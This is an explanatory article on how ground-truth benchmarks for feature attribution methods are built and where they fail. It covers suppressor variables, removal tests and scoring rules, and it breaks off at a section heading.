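# Testing feature attribution methods against known answers: how the benchmarks are built and where they go wrong

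## What attribution methods compute, and what a right answer could mean

A feature attribution method explains a single output of a machine learning model. It takes the model and one input and gives each part of the input a score; a high score means that the part mattered a lot to the output. The parts, or features, are pixels for a photograph, words for a text, columns for a row of a table and nodes for a graph. A doctor might use the scores to find the region of a scan that led the model to its diagnosis. An engineer might use them to discover that a classifier relies on something it should not, such as the patient's ID number.

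Researchers have proposed dozens of feature attribution methods over the past decade, and they often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means the same ordering of features and 0 means no relation. Deciding which method is right requires a known right answer, and nobody has one for an ordinary trained neural network. So researchers set up cases in which they know, or think they know, which features matter. They record those features as the ground-truth label and score attributions against it. How much a label can show about which method is right depends on what the methods compute.

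### One model, eight methods

Take a model with three numerical inputs:

f(x₁, x₂, x₃) = min(x₁, x₂) + min(x₃, 1)

A small neural network can exactly compute the function f(x₁, x₂, x₃) = min(x₁, x₂) + min(x₃, 1). The first term is the smaller of x₁ and x₂. The second rises with x₃ until x₃ reaches 1, then stays flat. At the input (2, 3, 2), the output is 2 + 1 = 3, and the question is how much of that 3 to attribute to each input.

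The gradient, ∂f/∂xᵢ, is the rate at which the output changes when one input changes by a tiny amount. Here x₁ is the smaller of the first pair, so a small change in x₁ changes the output by the same amount. Small changes in x₂ have no effect, and neither do small changes in x₃, which is on the flat part. The gradient is therefore (1, 0, 0). Gradient times input multiplies each rate by the value of the input, which gives (2, 0, 0). For a linear model, that product is the coefficient times the value.

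SmoothGrad, which *SmoothGrad* (2017) introduced to clean up speckled image maps, averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the input. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1, x₂ drops below x₁ in about 24% of the copies and x₃ drops below 1 in about 16%, so the average is roughly (0.76, 0.24, 0.16). With less noise, the average is closer to the plain gradient.

Integrated Gradients needs a reference input x′, a "nothing here" input such as an all-black image. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, defined the score of feature i by moving in a straight line from the reference input to the actual one and accumulating the gradient on the way:

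(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The scores always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. With a reference of (0, 0, 0), x₁ stays smaller than x₂ along the whole line, so it receives all 2 units from their term. x₃ receives 1 unit before its term stops changing. The scores are therefore (2, 0, 1).

SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, rests on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff. A feature's Shapley value is its average marginal contribution over all orders in which features could be added. If v(S) is the output when only the features in the set S are present, and there are n features, then

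φᵢ = Σ over S without i of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

If an absent feature counts as 0, adding x₁ raises the output by 2 in the three of six possible orders where x₂ comes before x₁, and by 0 in the other three. So x₁ gets the average, 1, and x₂ gets 1 by the same reasoning. Adding x₃ always raises the output by 1, so the Shapley values are (1, 1, 1).

LIME, as described in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), approximates the model f near one input with a linear function g, whose coefficients are the scores. It switches features on and off, records the model's output each time, and fits g by minimising Σ π(z)(f(z) − g(z))² plus a penalty for complexity. The weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²) shrinks as the distance D between the altered input and the original grows, and σ sets the width of this kernel. With all eight on/off patterns, Euclidean distance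 between patterns as D, and no penalty, the scores for this model are (2p, 2p, 1), where p = 1/(1 + e^(−1/σ²)). A very wide kernel gives (1, 1, 1) and a very narrow one gives (2, 2, 1), so the user's choice of σ can double two of the three scores. Lundberg and Lee proved that one particular weighting makes the same regression return Shapley values.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards from the output. At each layer, it divides a unit's relevance among the units that feed it, in proportion to their contributions: Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ, where zᵢⱼ is the value of unit i times its connection weight to unit j. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) showed that in a network of piecewise-linear units, LRP reduces to gradient times input. The attribution here is therefore (2, 0, 0), provided the constant in the third term is treated as a separate contributor and is assigned the remaining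 1.

Grad-CAM works only on convolutional image networks, so the three-input model has no Grad-CAM scores. The last convolutional layer of such a network outputs coarse grids Aᵏ, each marking where some pattern occurs in the image. For each grid, Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score with respect to the grid's values to get a weight αₖ. It then adds up the weighted grids and sets negative values to zero, which gives ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ). Software stretches the result to the size of the image, so Grad-CAM maps look like soft blobs.

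| Method | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | What the number measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 0 | 0 | Effect of a tiny change in this input |
| Gradient × input, LRP | 2 | 0 | 0 | Loss from setting the input to zero, if the model were a straight line |
| SmoothGrad (noise 1) | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.16 | Average effect of a tiny change in the neighbourhood |
| Integrated Gradients | 2 | 0 | 1 | Share of the rise from zero when all inputs grow together |
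| SHAP (absent = 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | Average gain from adding this input, over all orders |
| LIME (σ = 1) | 1.46 | 1.46 | 1 | Slope of the best linear summary of switching features off |
| Removing one input | 2 | 2 | 1 | Actual loss when this input alone goes to zero |

Every line of the table is arithmetically correct. Sundararajan and colleagues had already noticed that Integrated Gradients and Shapley values give different results on min(x₁, x₂), and conceded that preferring one result to the other is "somewhat subjective". The choice of reference input matters as much as the choice of method. For the model x₁ × x₂ at the input (1, 1), Sarpong and Commey show that Integrated Gradients gives (½, ½) from a reference of (0, 0), but (0, 1) from a reference of (1, 0), because only x₂ differs between that reference and the input. Setting (1, 1, 1) as the right answer for the three-input model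 therefore means choosing Shapley values in advance. A coarser label that only lists which inputs matter avoids some of this problem, but gradient and Integrated Gradients would still fail it on x₂.

### Testing by removal

The most common evaluation, the removal test, doesn't use labels. The evaluator deletes the highest-scoring features, for instance by painting those pixels grey, and measures the change in the model's output or accuracy. A steep fall counts in the attribution's favour.

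One difficulty is redundancy. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) gives a network that computes min(1, x₁ + x₂). On inputs of 0 and 1 this is logical OR, so the output is 1 if either input is 1. When both inputs are 1, removing either input alone changes nothing, because the other keeps the output at 1. The gradient is also zero for both. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values, with a baseline of (0, 0), give each input ½.

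If we add an input x₃ that the model ignores, a sensible ranking is (x₁, x₂, x₃) and a poor one is (x₃, x₁, x₂). After one deletion, the output is 1 under both rankings. After the second, it falls to 0 under the sensible ranking but stays at 1 under the poor one. A removal test can distinguish the two rankings only after it has removed the whole redundant group, which may be large in a photograph because neighbouring pixels carry much the same information.

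The other difficulty is that an input with parts removed is unlike the model's training data. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured this effect on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The network classified 76.68% of the intact test images correctly, but only 0.5% after a random 90% of the pixels were replaced with a constant colour. A new network trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information had survived, so most of the original drop came from the unfamiliarity of the damaged images rather than the importance of the missing pixels. The problem persists in newer models. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows that blacking out irrelevant regions of a brain scan can switch a classifier's output from "tumour"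 to "healthy", even though the tumour is still visible.

Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy called RemOve And Retrain (ROAR). It computes an attribution for every training and test image and replaces the top-scoring fraction of pixels in each with the average colour. It then trains new networks from scratch on the altered images and compares their test accuracy with the accuracy after random deletion. They first tried ROAR on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information, using the worst possible ranking, which reversed the correct order. Without retraining, accuracy still dropped quickly, which made the ranking look informative. With retraining, accuracy held until 75% of the features had been removed and only the four informative ones were left.

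On photographs, the familiar methods Gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop (a gradient variant that discards negative signals on the way back through the network) did no better than random deletion. They also did no better than an edge filter, a baseline that makes its map from the image without using the network. SmoothGrad did not improve the results. Two variants of SmoothGrad, one that squares the noisy gradients before averaging and one that takes their variance, did far better than random deletion.

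That ranking deserves less weight than it seemed to in 2018. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) processed finished attribution maps without using the model or the data, so the processing could not have added information about the model. The ROAR scores often improved anyway. They trace the improvement to a bias toward blurry maps and find the same pattern in ROAD, a variant of the test.

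The retrained network is also a different model from the one being explained, as Hooker and colleagues admit. Suppose a hospital's records hold two tests, A and B, that always agree and predict an infection equally well, and a model uses only A. An attribution that gives A all the credit is correct. But when ROAR deletes A and retrains, the new model learns to use B and accuracy stays the same, so the correct attribution looks worthless. *GANMEX* (2020) concludes that ROAR indicates which features are key to the dataset more than it measures any particular model.

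*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) describes a simpler check that needs neither labels nor deletion: replace a network's trained weights with random ones and see whether the maps change. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but Guided Backprop maps stayed the same. Guided Backprop therefore can't be relied on to show what a network has learned, though a method can pass this check and still be wrong.

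Sundararajan and colleagues report that every empirical test they could think of mixed up three sources of error: damage to the data, a misbehaving model and a misbehaving attribution method. They responded by requiring methods to satisfy mathematical properties such as completeness. But Integrated Gradients and Shapley values both satisfy completeness, yet they disagree in the table above. A label fixed in advance is meant to provide an outside standard that a method can fail, which neither removal nor axioms can supply.

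### Right about the data, or right about the model

The two hospital tests, A and B, show that an attribution can be right in two senses. A data-side label marks the features that predict the target given how the data were generated, whatever the trained model does, so it marks both A and B. A model-side label marks the features this particular model uses, which here means only A. An attribution of (1, 0) matches the model-side label perfectly but misses one of the two features in the data-side label. An attribution of (½, ½) finds both data-side features but gives half its credit to B, which the model ignores. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) draw the same distinction in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*. They choose the model-side label because, they argue, an explanation should describe how the model reaches its prediction even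 when the model relies on a spurious correlation.

Even a highly accurate model may not use every feature that labels based on the data mark as relevant. If features A and B carry the same information, a model that uses A, one that uses B and one that averages them are all equally accurate. A model can also depend on features that the labels mark as irrelevant, for example because it has memorised noise in its training set. An attribution method that correctly identifies those features will then be scored as producing false positives. Even the best possible model can depend on such a feature if the data contain a suppressor variable, which has no statistical link to the target but improves prediction by cancelling noise in another feature.

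SHAP has the same ambiguity. Lundberg and Lee define the output without a feature as the model's expected output given the remaining features. Suppose a model returns x₁ and ignores x₂, but x₂ is always a copy of x₁ in the data. Both features average 0, and both equal 1 in the input being explained. Knowing x₂ alone is enough to expect an output of 1, so under this conditional definition x₂ gets a Shapley value of ½ even though the model ignores it. Many implementations instead fill in absent features independently of the ones present, which gives x₂ a value of 0. The two versions agree when features are independent, but features in real data rarely are. Sarpong and Commey describe a standing dispute over which version to use. One side objects that the conditional version confuses association with causation, and the other objects that independent filling queries the model on combinations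 that never occur. When a benchmark has correlated features, data-side labels therefore favour the conditional version by design, while model-side labels favour independent filling.

Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model actually does, whereas plausibility is how well it matches what people think is important. Ribeiro and colleagues give an example of an explanation that was implausible but very probably faithful. Their classifier sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy, and LIME attributed one of its predictions to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re". No reader would pick those words, but "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The explanation was also useful because it revealed a fault in the data that neither the accuracy figure nor a more plausible attribution, such as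 one highlighting "God" and "church", would have revealed.

Researchers obtain labels in five main ways. They can generate the data using a rule they wrote to tie features to the target, which yields a data-side label. They can alter real data, for example by stamping a watermark on every image of one class. This label is also data-side until someone confirms that the trained model uses the watermark. They can remove one part of an input at a time and record the change in a trained model's output, which yields a model-side label but gives each of two redundant parts a zero, as in the OR example. They can build the model themselves, setting its weights or writing its rules by hand, so that they know its arithmetic. Or they can ask people to mark the regions or words that matter, which yields a standard of plausibility.

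### Turning a comparison into a number

An evaluator who has a label must still choose a scoring rule. Suppose an image has ten pixels and the label marks the first three. A method assigns 10, −7 and 3 to those pixels, and 8, 5, 4, 2, 1, 0 and 0 to the other seven.

Attribution share is the fraction of total absolute attribution that falls inside the labelled region. If the absolute scores sum to 20 inside the region and 40 over the whole image, the share is 0.5. If the region covers 30% of the pixels, a map that gives every pixel the same nonzero score would get a share of 0.3. Papers should report this baseline alongside any attribution share.

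Top-k precision is the fraction of the k highest-scoring features that the label marks. k is often set to the size of the labelled region. The top three scores by absolute size are 10, 8 and 7. Two of them belong to marked pixels, so the precision is 0.67.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen marked pixel scores higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one, with ties counting half. With three marked pixels and seven unmarked ones, there are 21 pairs to compare. The marked pixel that scores 10 is higher than all seven unmarked pixels, the one that scores 7 is higher than six, and the one that scores 3 is higher than four, so the AUROC is 17/21, or 0.81. A random map scores 0.5 on average.

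All of these figures come from ranking pixels by the size of their scores, ignoring signs, so −7 counts as a large score. If the evaluator keeps the signs, the same map puts the second pixel at the bottom of the ranking, and precision falls to 0.33 and AUROC to 0.52, barely above chance. The treatment of signs also affects real evaluations. In Hooker and colleagues' experiments, squaring the gradient scores before ranking them raised their performance from below random deletion to slightly above it.

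The rules can also rank two methods in opposite orders. A second method that puts 10 on the first pixel and 0 everywhere else has an attribution share of 1.0, which is the maximum and twice the first method's share. Its AUROC is only 0.67, compared with 0.81 for the first method, because two marked pixels are tied with all the unmarked ones. Its top-3 precision averages 0.48 if ties are broken at random. Attribution share falls when credit lands outside the marked region but not when some pixels inside it get no credit, whereas AUROC falls in the second case. If the model in fact uses only the first of three redundant pixels, the second method is exactly right, and its AUROC is low because the label marks two pixels too many.

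## Linear data with a feature that only cancels noise

*Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* (2018) gives the example of a voxel, one small cube of a brain scan, that contains no information about the stimulus a person is seeing. A linear model trained to identify the stimulus may still give that voxel a large negative weight, because this cancels noise that the voxel shares with an informative one. Such a feature is called a suppressor variable. In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (XAI is short for explainable AI), Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark that tests whether attribution methods give importance to these features, which predict nothing on their own.

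### No signal, twice the weight

The simplest case has two features and a target y:

x₁ = a₁s + d₁r

x₂ = d₂r

y = s

Here s is the signal and r is the distractor, a source of noise unrelated to s. Feature x₁ mixes s and r, and x₂ contains only r. The linear model that recovers y exactly has weights w₁ = 1/a₁ and w₂ = −d₁/(a₁d₂). With a₁ = 1, d₁ = 1 and d₂ = 0.5, the weights are (1, −2), so the feature unrelated to y gets a weight twice as large in magnitude as the informative one.

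A sample with s = 3 and r = 4 has x₁ = 7 and x₂ = 2, so the model correctly outputs 7 − 2 × 2 = 3. If r is −2 instead, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, and the output is still 1 − 2 × (−1) = 3. The distractor cancels whatever its value. The size of the weight on x₂ depends only on how strongly the distractor is present in x₂. If d₂ were 0.1, the weight would be −10, although x₂ would be no more informative than before.

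Suppose s and r are independent standard normal variables. Then x₁ alone explains half the variance of y, x₂ alone explains none of it, and together they explain all of it.

In a medical example from Wilming and colleagues, y is a disease, s is a perfect physiological marker for it, and r is the marker's baseline, which differs between the sexes even though the disease is equally common in both. A model that subtracts the baseline diagnoses better, but a clinician who sees a large importance score for sex may wrongly conclude that sex is related to the disease.

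One method avoids this by scoring each feature by its covariance with the model's output instead of by its weight. The result is called the linear activation pattern, or Pattern, and comes from earlier work on brain imaging. To compute it, multiply the covariance matrix of the features by the weights. In the example x₁ has variance 2, x₂ has variance 0.25, and their covariance is 0.5:

x₁: 2 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2) = 1

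x₂: 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × (−2) = 0

Pattern therefore gives x₂ an attribution of zero. The table compares Pattern with other methods on the same model. Methods that require a sample use (7, 2), and the reference input is zero.

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | Computed from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −2 | Model |
| Gradient × input, LRP, Integrated Gradients | 7 | −4 | Model and sample |
| SHAP, absent features filled in independently | 7 | −4 | Model, sample and feature averages |
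| SHAP, conditional version | 3.25 | −0.25 | Model, sample and feature correlations |
| Permutation importance | 4 | 2 | Model and data |
| FIRM | 0.71 | 0 | Model and data |
| Pattern | 1 | 0 | Model and data |

Permutation importance is the rise in mean squared error after shuffling one feature's values across samples. FIRM, the feature importance ranking measure, is calculated by averaging the model's output at each value of a feature and taking the standard deviation of those averages.

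The conditional version of SHAP accounts for the correlations but still gives x₂ a nonzero score. Given x₁ = 7 alone, the expected output is 3.5. Given x₂ alone, it stays at 0, and given both it is 3. The score of x₂ is half the change from 3.5 to 3, or −0.25. In the sample with r = −2, the same calculation gives x₂ a score of +1.25, although y has not changed.

### A feature must be related to the target

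An evaluator needs a label for which features are important before calling any of these scores wrong. Wilming and colleagues propose that a feature may count as important only if it is statistically dependent on the target. Formally, feature d belongs to the set of potentially important features if p(x_d, y) ≠ p(x_d) p(y) for some values of x_d and y. In the two-feature example, that set contains only x₁. This label depends only on the data, so it is available before anyone trains a model.

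The rule is a necessary condition for importance but not a sufficient one, since a model may ignore a feature that predicts the target. Credit given to a feature outside the label is therefore a false positive, but a low score for a feature inside it may be correct.

Wilming and colleagues justify the condition by arguing that people assume the features highlighted in an explanation have a real relationship with the target. A doctor who sees a suppressor highlighted may infer that it is linked to the disease or, if they know it isn't, may decide that the model is untrustworthy even though it is using the feature sensibly.

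### The 64-pixel benchmark

The benchmark extends the example to images of 8×8 pixels. Each image is a weighted sum of three parts:

x = λ₁ay + λ₂dρ + λ₃η

The class y is −1 or 1 with equal probability. The signal pattern a has two blobs of opposite sign, one in the upper left corner and one in the lower left. The distractor pattern d has blobs in the upper left and upper right, and a random number ρ sets its strength in each image. The last part, η, is random noise with correlations between pixels. Because signal and distractor overlap in the upper left, a classifier can use the upper right corner to remove the distractor from the upper left one. The ground truth marks the pixels where a is not zero, so any credit in the right half of the image is a false positive.

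Wilming and colleagues generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images and repeated the experiment at five signal strengths, from λ₁ = 0 to λ₁ = 0.08. They trained linear classifiers on 800 images from each dataset and kept 200 for validation. Validation accuracy rose from chance at zero signal to nearly perfect at the highest strength.

They scored the absolute attributions by AUROC and by precision at 90% specificity. The latter is the fraction of marked pixels among those above a threshold, where the threshold is the lowest that keeps at least 90% of the unmarked pixels below it. This precision measure suits a necessary condition better than AUROC because it largely disregards marked pixels with low scores, which the classifier may not have used. The methods ranked similarly on both measures.

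Without any signal, every method scored about 0.5 on AUROC, as it should. With a strong signal, they separated:

- Pattern and FIRM approached perfect scores, as did PatternNet and PatternAttribution, which carry the activation-pattern idea backwards through a neural network.
- SHAP, LRP and Deep Taylor Decomposition, a generalisation of LRP, reached moderate scores. The SHAP runs used the version that accounts for correlations.
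- LIME and permutation importance levelled off near an AUROC of 0.6.

Permutation importance and LRP scored the upper right corner, which contains no signal, much higher than the lower left, which contains signal and no distractor. Permutation importance also produces sparse maps, which lowers its AUROC, but that explains only part of its poor result. When Wilming and colleagues removed the lower left blob, so that the classifiers had to rely more on cancellation, the failures got worse.

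This comparison favored Pattern. For the best linear classifier, Pattern converges on the signal pattern a as the amount of data grows, and the label is the set of pixels where a is not zero. A score that ignored the classifier and computed each pixel's covariance with the class would do just as well, so the benchmark cannot distinguish a method that explains the classifier from one that describes the data. Wilming and colleagues noticed a related problem with PatternNet and PatternAttribution, whose maps for single images closely matched their average maps and barely resembled the images being explained.

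Pattern's score of zero for x₂ also depends on the model being the best one. A model that ignores x₂ and outputs x₁/2, the best prediction from x₁ alone, still has half of r in its output, so x₂ has a covariance of 0.25 with that output. Pattern therefore gives x₂ a positive score in the model that ignores it and zero in the model that uses it. Both scores correctly reflect whether the distractor is present in the output, but they are the wrong way round for showing which inputs the model uses. Under the dependence rule, the 0.25 is also a false positive, because x₂ is unrelated to y regardless of the model. The benchmark was unlikely to expose this, because Wilming and colleagues trained their classifiers without regularisation, a penalty on large weights that would have weakened the cancellation.

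### Which methods can return a zero

A benchmark with random noise and default settings cannot show whether a method failed in principle or only in practice. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) settles this for a two-feature classification problem by deriving formulas for each method. Feature x₁ is the class, −1 or 1, plus noise with standard deviation s₁. Feature x₂, the suppressor, is pure noise with standard deviation s₂, and the two noises have correlation c. The best linear classifier has weights in the ratio 1 to −c·s₁/s₂, so the weight on x₂ is zero only when c is zero. With c = 0.8 and noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5, the scaled weights are about 0.70 and −0.71.

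Most methods' scores for x₂ reflect that weight. The gradient is the weight itself, and LIME's coefficients are approximately proportional to it. Integrated Gradients multiplies it by the distance from the reference input. Both versions of SHAP give x₂ a nonzero score. So do counterfactual explanations, which look for the smallest change to the input that reverses the decision, because that change alters x₂ as well as x₁.

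Deleting or shuffling x₂ raises the classifier's error whenever c is not zero, so removal tests also give higher scores to attributions that credit the suppressor. These tests cannot be used to decide whether the suppressor should get credit, because they define any feature whose loss hurts the model as important.

Pattern and FIRM give x₂ exactly zero. So do M-plots, which are curves of the model's average output against one feature, and one variant of Shapley values based on explained variance. The Shapley variant gives zero only if a single model is used for all feature subsets; if a separate model is trained for each subset, x₂ gets a nonzero score. The successful methods all relate one feature at a time to the output or the target. Wilming and colleagues attribute the successes more broadly to the use of correlations in the training data, but conditional SHAP uses those correlations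 too and still gives x₂ a nonzero score.

The analysis covers only linear models and a suppressor with no signal. If x₂ contained any of the signal, it would be dependent on the target, and the rule would no longer determine its correct score. Pattern also applies only to linear models, though *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) extends the idea to local explanations of non-linear ones.

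Another possible fix is whitening, which removes the correlations before training. Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, combined five whitening procedures with 16 attribution methods on small-image tasks, some of them non-linear. Three of the procedures brought average scores close to those on data without correlated backgrounds, but the gains varied widely across attribution methods and models.

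The two-feature example shows a drawback of this approach. Subtracting from x₁ the part that x₂ can predict leaves x₁ − 2x₂, which is the signal s. A model trained on the new features needs only that one, so x₂ gets no credit. But x₂ is still used to cancel the noise during preprocessing, which the attribution doesn't show. If we instead subtract from x₂ the part that x₁ can predict, the new second feature is x₂ − x₁/4 = (r − s)/4, which contains signal and so may count as important under the rule.

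### The objection that the model does use it

The obvious objection to the benchmark is that the model uses x₂, with a weight of −2. Setting x₂ to zero in the sample (7, 2) changes the output from 3 to 7. Removing it and retraining leaves half the variance of y unexplained. An attribution that credits x₂ is therefore right about the model, and if the benchmark labels it a false positive, it tests something other than whether attributions are right about the model.

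Versions of this argument are older than the benchmark. Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues responded to the original brain-imaging work on Pattern in *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging* (2015). They proposed that features unrelated to the stimulus that still help to identify it "provide brain state context". They regard it as useful that a predictive model can find such features, and blame the misunderstandings on careless interpretation. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) argues that attributions for a model's output should break the dependence between features, as the version of SHAP that gives x₂ a score of −4 does.

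Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the right choice depends on the application. In one experiment they trained a model to predict loan defaults, ranked each applicant's features by SHAP score and replaced up to ten of them, one at a time, with the average value. The predicted risk fell much faster when the ranking came from SHAP with independent filling than when it came from the conditional version. This test favours a model-side answer by design, since it measures success by the model's own prediction. In another experiment they used real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of them, and the conditional version found more of the 40. Neither version follows the dependence rule, as both give x₂ a nonzero score. For Chen and colleagues, being "true to the data" means sharing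 credit among correlated features, and suppressors can still receive some.

Wilming and colleagues accept that knowing a feature's influence on a model's output can be useful, for instance in debugging. Their first reply is that people will take the score as evidence about the disease rather than about the model's arithmetic. The benchmark does not test this claim about human behaviour.

Their other reply is that x₁ and x₂ cannot vary independently, because both contain r. When r changes, both features change and the output stays the same. Changing x₂ affects the prediction only if x₂ is artificially edited on its own. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) extend the point to an even simpler case, x₁ = y − x₂. The best model adds the two features, and its output is statistically independent of x₂. They question whether "using a feature" has a clear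 meaning in such a case.

This reply is convincing only while the relationship between the features holds. Suppose a technician recalibrates the second sensor so that x₂ equals r instead of r/2. The model then outputs s + r − 2r = s − r, and its predictions are as noisy as if it had never cancelled anything. A hospital that stopped recording x₂ because its score was zero would also lose accuracy. Both risks are visible in the gradient but not in Pattern's scores. But relying on a suppressor is not in itself a fault. *Feature salience* (2026), a study of watermarked images, advises against "correcting" a model that uses a watermark only to cancel noise.

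Haufe and colleagues conclude that the dispute cannot end until researchers state which problem an explanation is meant to solve. They call the dependence rule the Statistical Association Property and describe it as "necessary, though not sufficient" for three purposes: checking models and data, scientific discovery, and finding what to change to get a different outcome. They want researchers to start with what users need to know, turn that into a formal requirement, and only then design a method, analyse it mathematically and test it on data with known answers. They argue that researchers usually design the algorithm first and look for uses afterwards. They concede that a developer who wants to delete unused inputs needs a different answer from a doctor or a regulator.

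In their example of a hiring model, a nonzero weight on an applicant's sex might mean that the model favours one sex, or that it is removing differences related to sex from the other inputs. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) connects such cases to formal definitions of fairness. Demographic parity requires predictions to be statistically independent of the protected attribute. Individual fairness, in the paper's formulation, requires that a prediction not change when the attribute alone changes. If x₂ records the applicant's group, the model with weights (1, −2) satisfies demographic parity but violates individual fairness. Pattern is therefore suited to checking demographic parity, and the gradient to checking individual fairness.

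### Separating the questions

Raskutti and colleagues distinguish several ways a feature can be irrelevant and argue that researchers should judge each method by the notion it targets. They take no position on suppressors. The table applies four of their notions to x₂ and two other features. One is hospital test B from the earlier example, in a model that uses only test A, which always gives the same result as B. The other is one of two independent fair coin flips whose exclusive or (XOR) is the target, which is 1 if the flips differ and 0 if they match.

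| Question | x₂ | Test B | XOR input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the feature, on its own, related to the target? | No | Yes | No |
| Does it add information to the other features? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Does the lowest achievable error rise without it? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Does the model's output change if it alone changes? | Yes | No | Yes |

The dependence rule uses the first row as its data-side label, and a model-side label uses the last. The two labels give opposite answers for x₂ and test B. A benchmark with the data-side label can detect a method that would lead a medical researcher to investigate a variable unrelated to the disease, but not one that credits test B in a model that doesn't use it. A benchmark with the model-side label can detect the error about test B, but it gives a perfect score to an attribution that might lead the researcher to investigate x₂.

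The XOR column reveals a problem with the rule even as a statement about data. Each coin is independent of the target, so under the rule neither can count as important, yet together they determine the target completely. Wilming and colleagues had dismissed settings where a real relationship leaves no statistical trace as mostly irrelevant in practice, though they acknowledged that non-linear tasks might need a different definition. *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) goes further, stating that looking at one feature at a time is not enough because interactions create information that no single feature has. Haufe also co-authored the benchmark.

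Their alternative requires knowledge of causes. In their main example, a patient eats breakfast before a glucose test for diabetes. The reading is

G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + U

where C is the carbohydrate intake, Y is 1 if the patient has diabetes and 0 otherwise, and U is noise with a standard deviation of 10. In this example 15% of patients have diabetes, and breakfast has no effect on who does. Yet ordinary conditional Shapley values make a large breakfast look protective, because it offers another explanation for a high reading.

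Martin and Haufe change one step of the Shapley calculation by treating the other features as if someone had set them by hand, rather than as observed. A glucose reading set by hand no longer depends on breakfast or diabetes, so breakfast provides no clue about diabetes and scores zero. An XOR input still gets credit, because what it implies about the target depends on the other coin's value. However, the user must supply a causal diagram, which data alone generally cannot provide.

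Breakfast is relevant to the diagnosis even if the causal diagram is correct. By the formula above, a patient with a reading of 130 has about a 97% chance of diabetes after a carbohydrate intake of 30, but only about a 0.2% chance after an intake of 90. A doctor checking why a model cleared a patient with the higher intake would want the explanation to mention breakfast, while a researcher looking for causes of diabetes would not.

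A single score per feature cannot serve both of them. *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution* (König, Günther and von Luxburg, 2024) divides a feature's importance into three parts: what it predicts alone, what it contributes through interactions, and what it gains or loses through its statistical dependence on other features. In the two-feature example, removing x₂ and retraining reduces the explained variance of y from 100% to 50%, and the paper's formula assigns all 50 points to dependence. Removing an XOR input reduces the explained variance by 100 points, all of which the formula assigns to interaction. Neither feature predicts anything alone, so the dependence rule treats them alike, but the breakdown shows that one cancels noise and the other contributes through an interaction. The breakdown describes the best possible predictor for the data, but a particular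 trained model may combine the features differently.

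## Simple shapes on controlled backgrounds

The 64-pixel benchmark has a single linear task, so it cannot test attribution methods on targets that depend on combinations of features, such as XOR. *XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) adds tasks of that kind. It keeps the planted signal simple and varies the background and how the signal determines the class.

### Four tasks built from two shapes

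The signal consists of tetrominoes, the four-block pieces of the game Tetris, in a T shape and an L shape. Each image has 64×64 pixels and belongs to one of two classes. In three of the four tasks, an image is a weighted sum of a shape pattern a and a background η:

x = αa + (1 − α)η

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the signal. The tasks are:

- **Linear.** One class has a T near the top left corner, and the other has an L near the bottom right corner.
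- **Multiplicative.** The positions are the same, but the shape scales the background instead of adding to it: x = (1 − αa)η. On a noise background, the pixels under the shape keep the same average and only their spread changes, so a weighted sum of pixels is little help.
- **Translated and rotated.** The T or L can appear anywhere, turned by any multiple of 90 degrees.
- **XOR.** Both shapes appear in every image, and each is either brighter or darker than the background. In one class the two shapes match, and in the other they differ.

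Each task comes with three backgrounds: white noise, in which every pixel varies independently; smoothed noise, in which nearby pixels are similar; and photographs from ImageNet. That makes twelve datasets of 40,000 images each. On smoothed noise, the value of a pixel just outside a shape is a rough estimate of the background underneath the shape. A model can subtract that estimate to isolate the shape, so background pixels can act as suppressor variables.

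Clark and colleagues tested 16 attribution methods, including LIME, LRP, Integrated Gradients and versions of SHAP, on three architectures (a linear classifier, a fully connected network and a convolutional network). They also scored four baselines that don't use the model: the Sobel and Laplace edge filters, random values and the input image itself. If a method scores no better than these baselines, its score isn't evidence that it has captured anything about the model.

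### When an empty corner matters

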